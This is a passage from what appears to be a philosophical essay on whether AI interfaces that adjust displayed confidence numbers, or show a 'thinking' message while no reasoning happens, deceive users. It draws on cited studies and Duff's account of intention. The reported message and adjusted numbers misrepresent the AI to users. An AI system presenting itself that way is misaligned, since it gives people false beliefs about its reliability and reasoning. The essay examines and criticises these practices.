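| Above 8 | A 10-second wait before the user could decide | Less inappropriate reliance |

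The researchers tested the two delays only on lay people. They also had lay people work with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. When the model adapted its explanations to their trust, people with low trust rejected 44% of its right answers instead of 65%, and people with high trust accepted 42% of its wrong ones instead of 56%. Explanations helped less when shown on every problem than when shown only at very low or very high trust.

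The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The researchers assigned people to groups at random but compared the groups when trust was low or high, and earlier explanations could have changed whose trust was at those levels. The results cover only problems on which the user first disagreed with the AI.

This system uses the trust rating to decide when the AI should intervene, as a doctor uses a patient's age to choose a dose. The designer doesn't need to change the rating. The explanations do target beliefs about the particular answer, but they do so by giving reasons the user can assess. Some of those reasons were bad, because the researchers had GPT-4o write a supporting explanation for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Even so, people became better at telling good advice from bad.

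The "thinking" message targeted a belief more directly. No extra reasoning was taking place, and Srinivasan and Thomason hoped that the message would correct trust that was too low. The message is hard to reconcile with their statement that they don't condone manipulating users by misrepresenting the AI's beliefs. The forced wait worked better and needed no false statement, but the two delays are hard to compare because they came at different moments and addressed opposite problems.

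### Whether the plan survives disclosure

The contrast between the message and the wait suggests a test that doesn't require asking designers what they intended. The test is whether a plan to raise reliance would still work if users knew exactly what the system does. If the plan would fail once users learned that the number was adjusted, it depends on their taking the number as the system's own estimate.

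The criterion gives sensible answers in simple cases. A fee cut still makes delegation cheaper after the provider explains it, and a forced wait still gives people time to think. A message that the AI is thinking would be pointless if it added that the AI was doing nothing. The clinic's adjusted display would also stop working if the adjustment were explained to the manager, because she would raise her cut-off.

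But a plan can fail after disclosure for other reasons. Suppose a company cuts its fee to collect more data, and users leave when they learn why. The lower fee never depended on a false belief about reliability. To avoid confusing the two cases, the disclosure should state the size of the adjustment but not the motive. If informed users then rely on the system about as much as people with a calibrated display do, the extra reliance probably depended on users taking the numbers as reports.

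Designers can object that depending on a belief isn't the same as aiming at it. Stan the burglar depends on the homeowner's belief that she has to be at work on Monday, but he does nothing to produce it. Similarly, a designer may depend on users' existing belief that displays show honest estimates.

This objection holds for that background belief. But a liar also depends on his listener's existing belief that he is honest, and he still tries to produce a further belief in what he says. Similarly, users who trust the display form a new belief from an adjusted number, such as that this answer is 86% likely to be right. If the designer expects people to follow the answer for that reason, the new belief is part of her plan. Failure after disclosure shows that the plan depends on the background belief, but we need evidence of how she expected the number to work to show that she aims at the new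 one.

A plan can also keep working after users learn about it and still have misled them beforehand. Suppose 50 out of 100 users follow an answer with a calibrated display, 70 follow it with an adjusted one, and 66 still follow it after learning about the adjustment. Most of the increase doesn't depend on users being unaware of the adjustment. But before the disclosure, 60 users may have taken the adjusted number literally, many of whom would have followed the answer anyway out of habit or because of a rule. Their false beliefs contributed little to the plan's success, but a doctor among them might still have repeated the number to a patient.

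### Designers who don't mind how it works

Many designers could honestly say that they don't care whether a number produces reliance through belief or habit. Duff describes a man so desperate to leave London that he boards the first available plane, knowing that it is going to Manchester. He doesn't intend to go to Manchester, because landing at Luton would have been just as successful. An indifferent designer might similarly say that she intends only reliance and not the false belief, even if she knows that the number will produce both.

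The comparison fails if the critics are right about how the number works. On their account, the false belief leads the user to follow the answer, so it is more like the man's plane than his arrival in Manchester, which does nothing to get him out of London. He would have been happy to take a train, but he still intends to take the plane. Duff makes a similar point in *Intention in Action* about someone who chooses between two equally quick routes home "for no particular reason" and still intends to take the route he chose. A designer who knows that her number works by changing beliefs, and uses it for that reason, intends to change them even if another method would have suited her equally well.

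The case is different if the designer doesn't know that she is using a false belief. *Plans and their Accomplishment* imagines someone who follows instructions to enter a zoo at night and kill the first mammal he sees, which turns out to be the zookeeper. He argues that he intended to kill only a mammal, since he didn't care whether it was human. Few people would accept this defence, but he could see what he was shooting at. A designer who picks numbers with a user model may have no idea how they affect people's beliefs. Until she finds out, it seems wrong to say that she aims at a false belief, though she is using one.

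She could find out fairly easily by asking users how likely they think each answer is to be right, or by telling some of them about the adjustment. If she suspects the numbers mislead people and decides not to check, she is knowingly taking a risk with their beliefs. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledged that their display could mislead, so they had at least foreseen the possibility.

Even a designer who only foresees the false beliefs has to answer for them. Duff distinguishes what a person *intends* from what she does *intentionally*. She also brings about a side effect intentionally if she foresaw it and it gave her a reason not to act. Mr Barrett didn't intend to kill the people who lived near the prison, but if he was certain that they would die, he killed them intentionally. The chance of misleading users is a reason not to adjust a number. A designer who adjusts it anyway, sure that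 the change will mislead users, therefore misleads them intentionally, whether or not she targets their beliefs.
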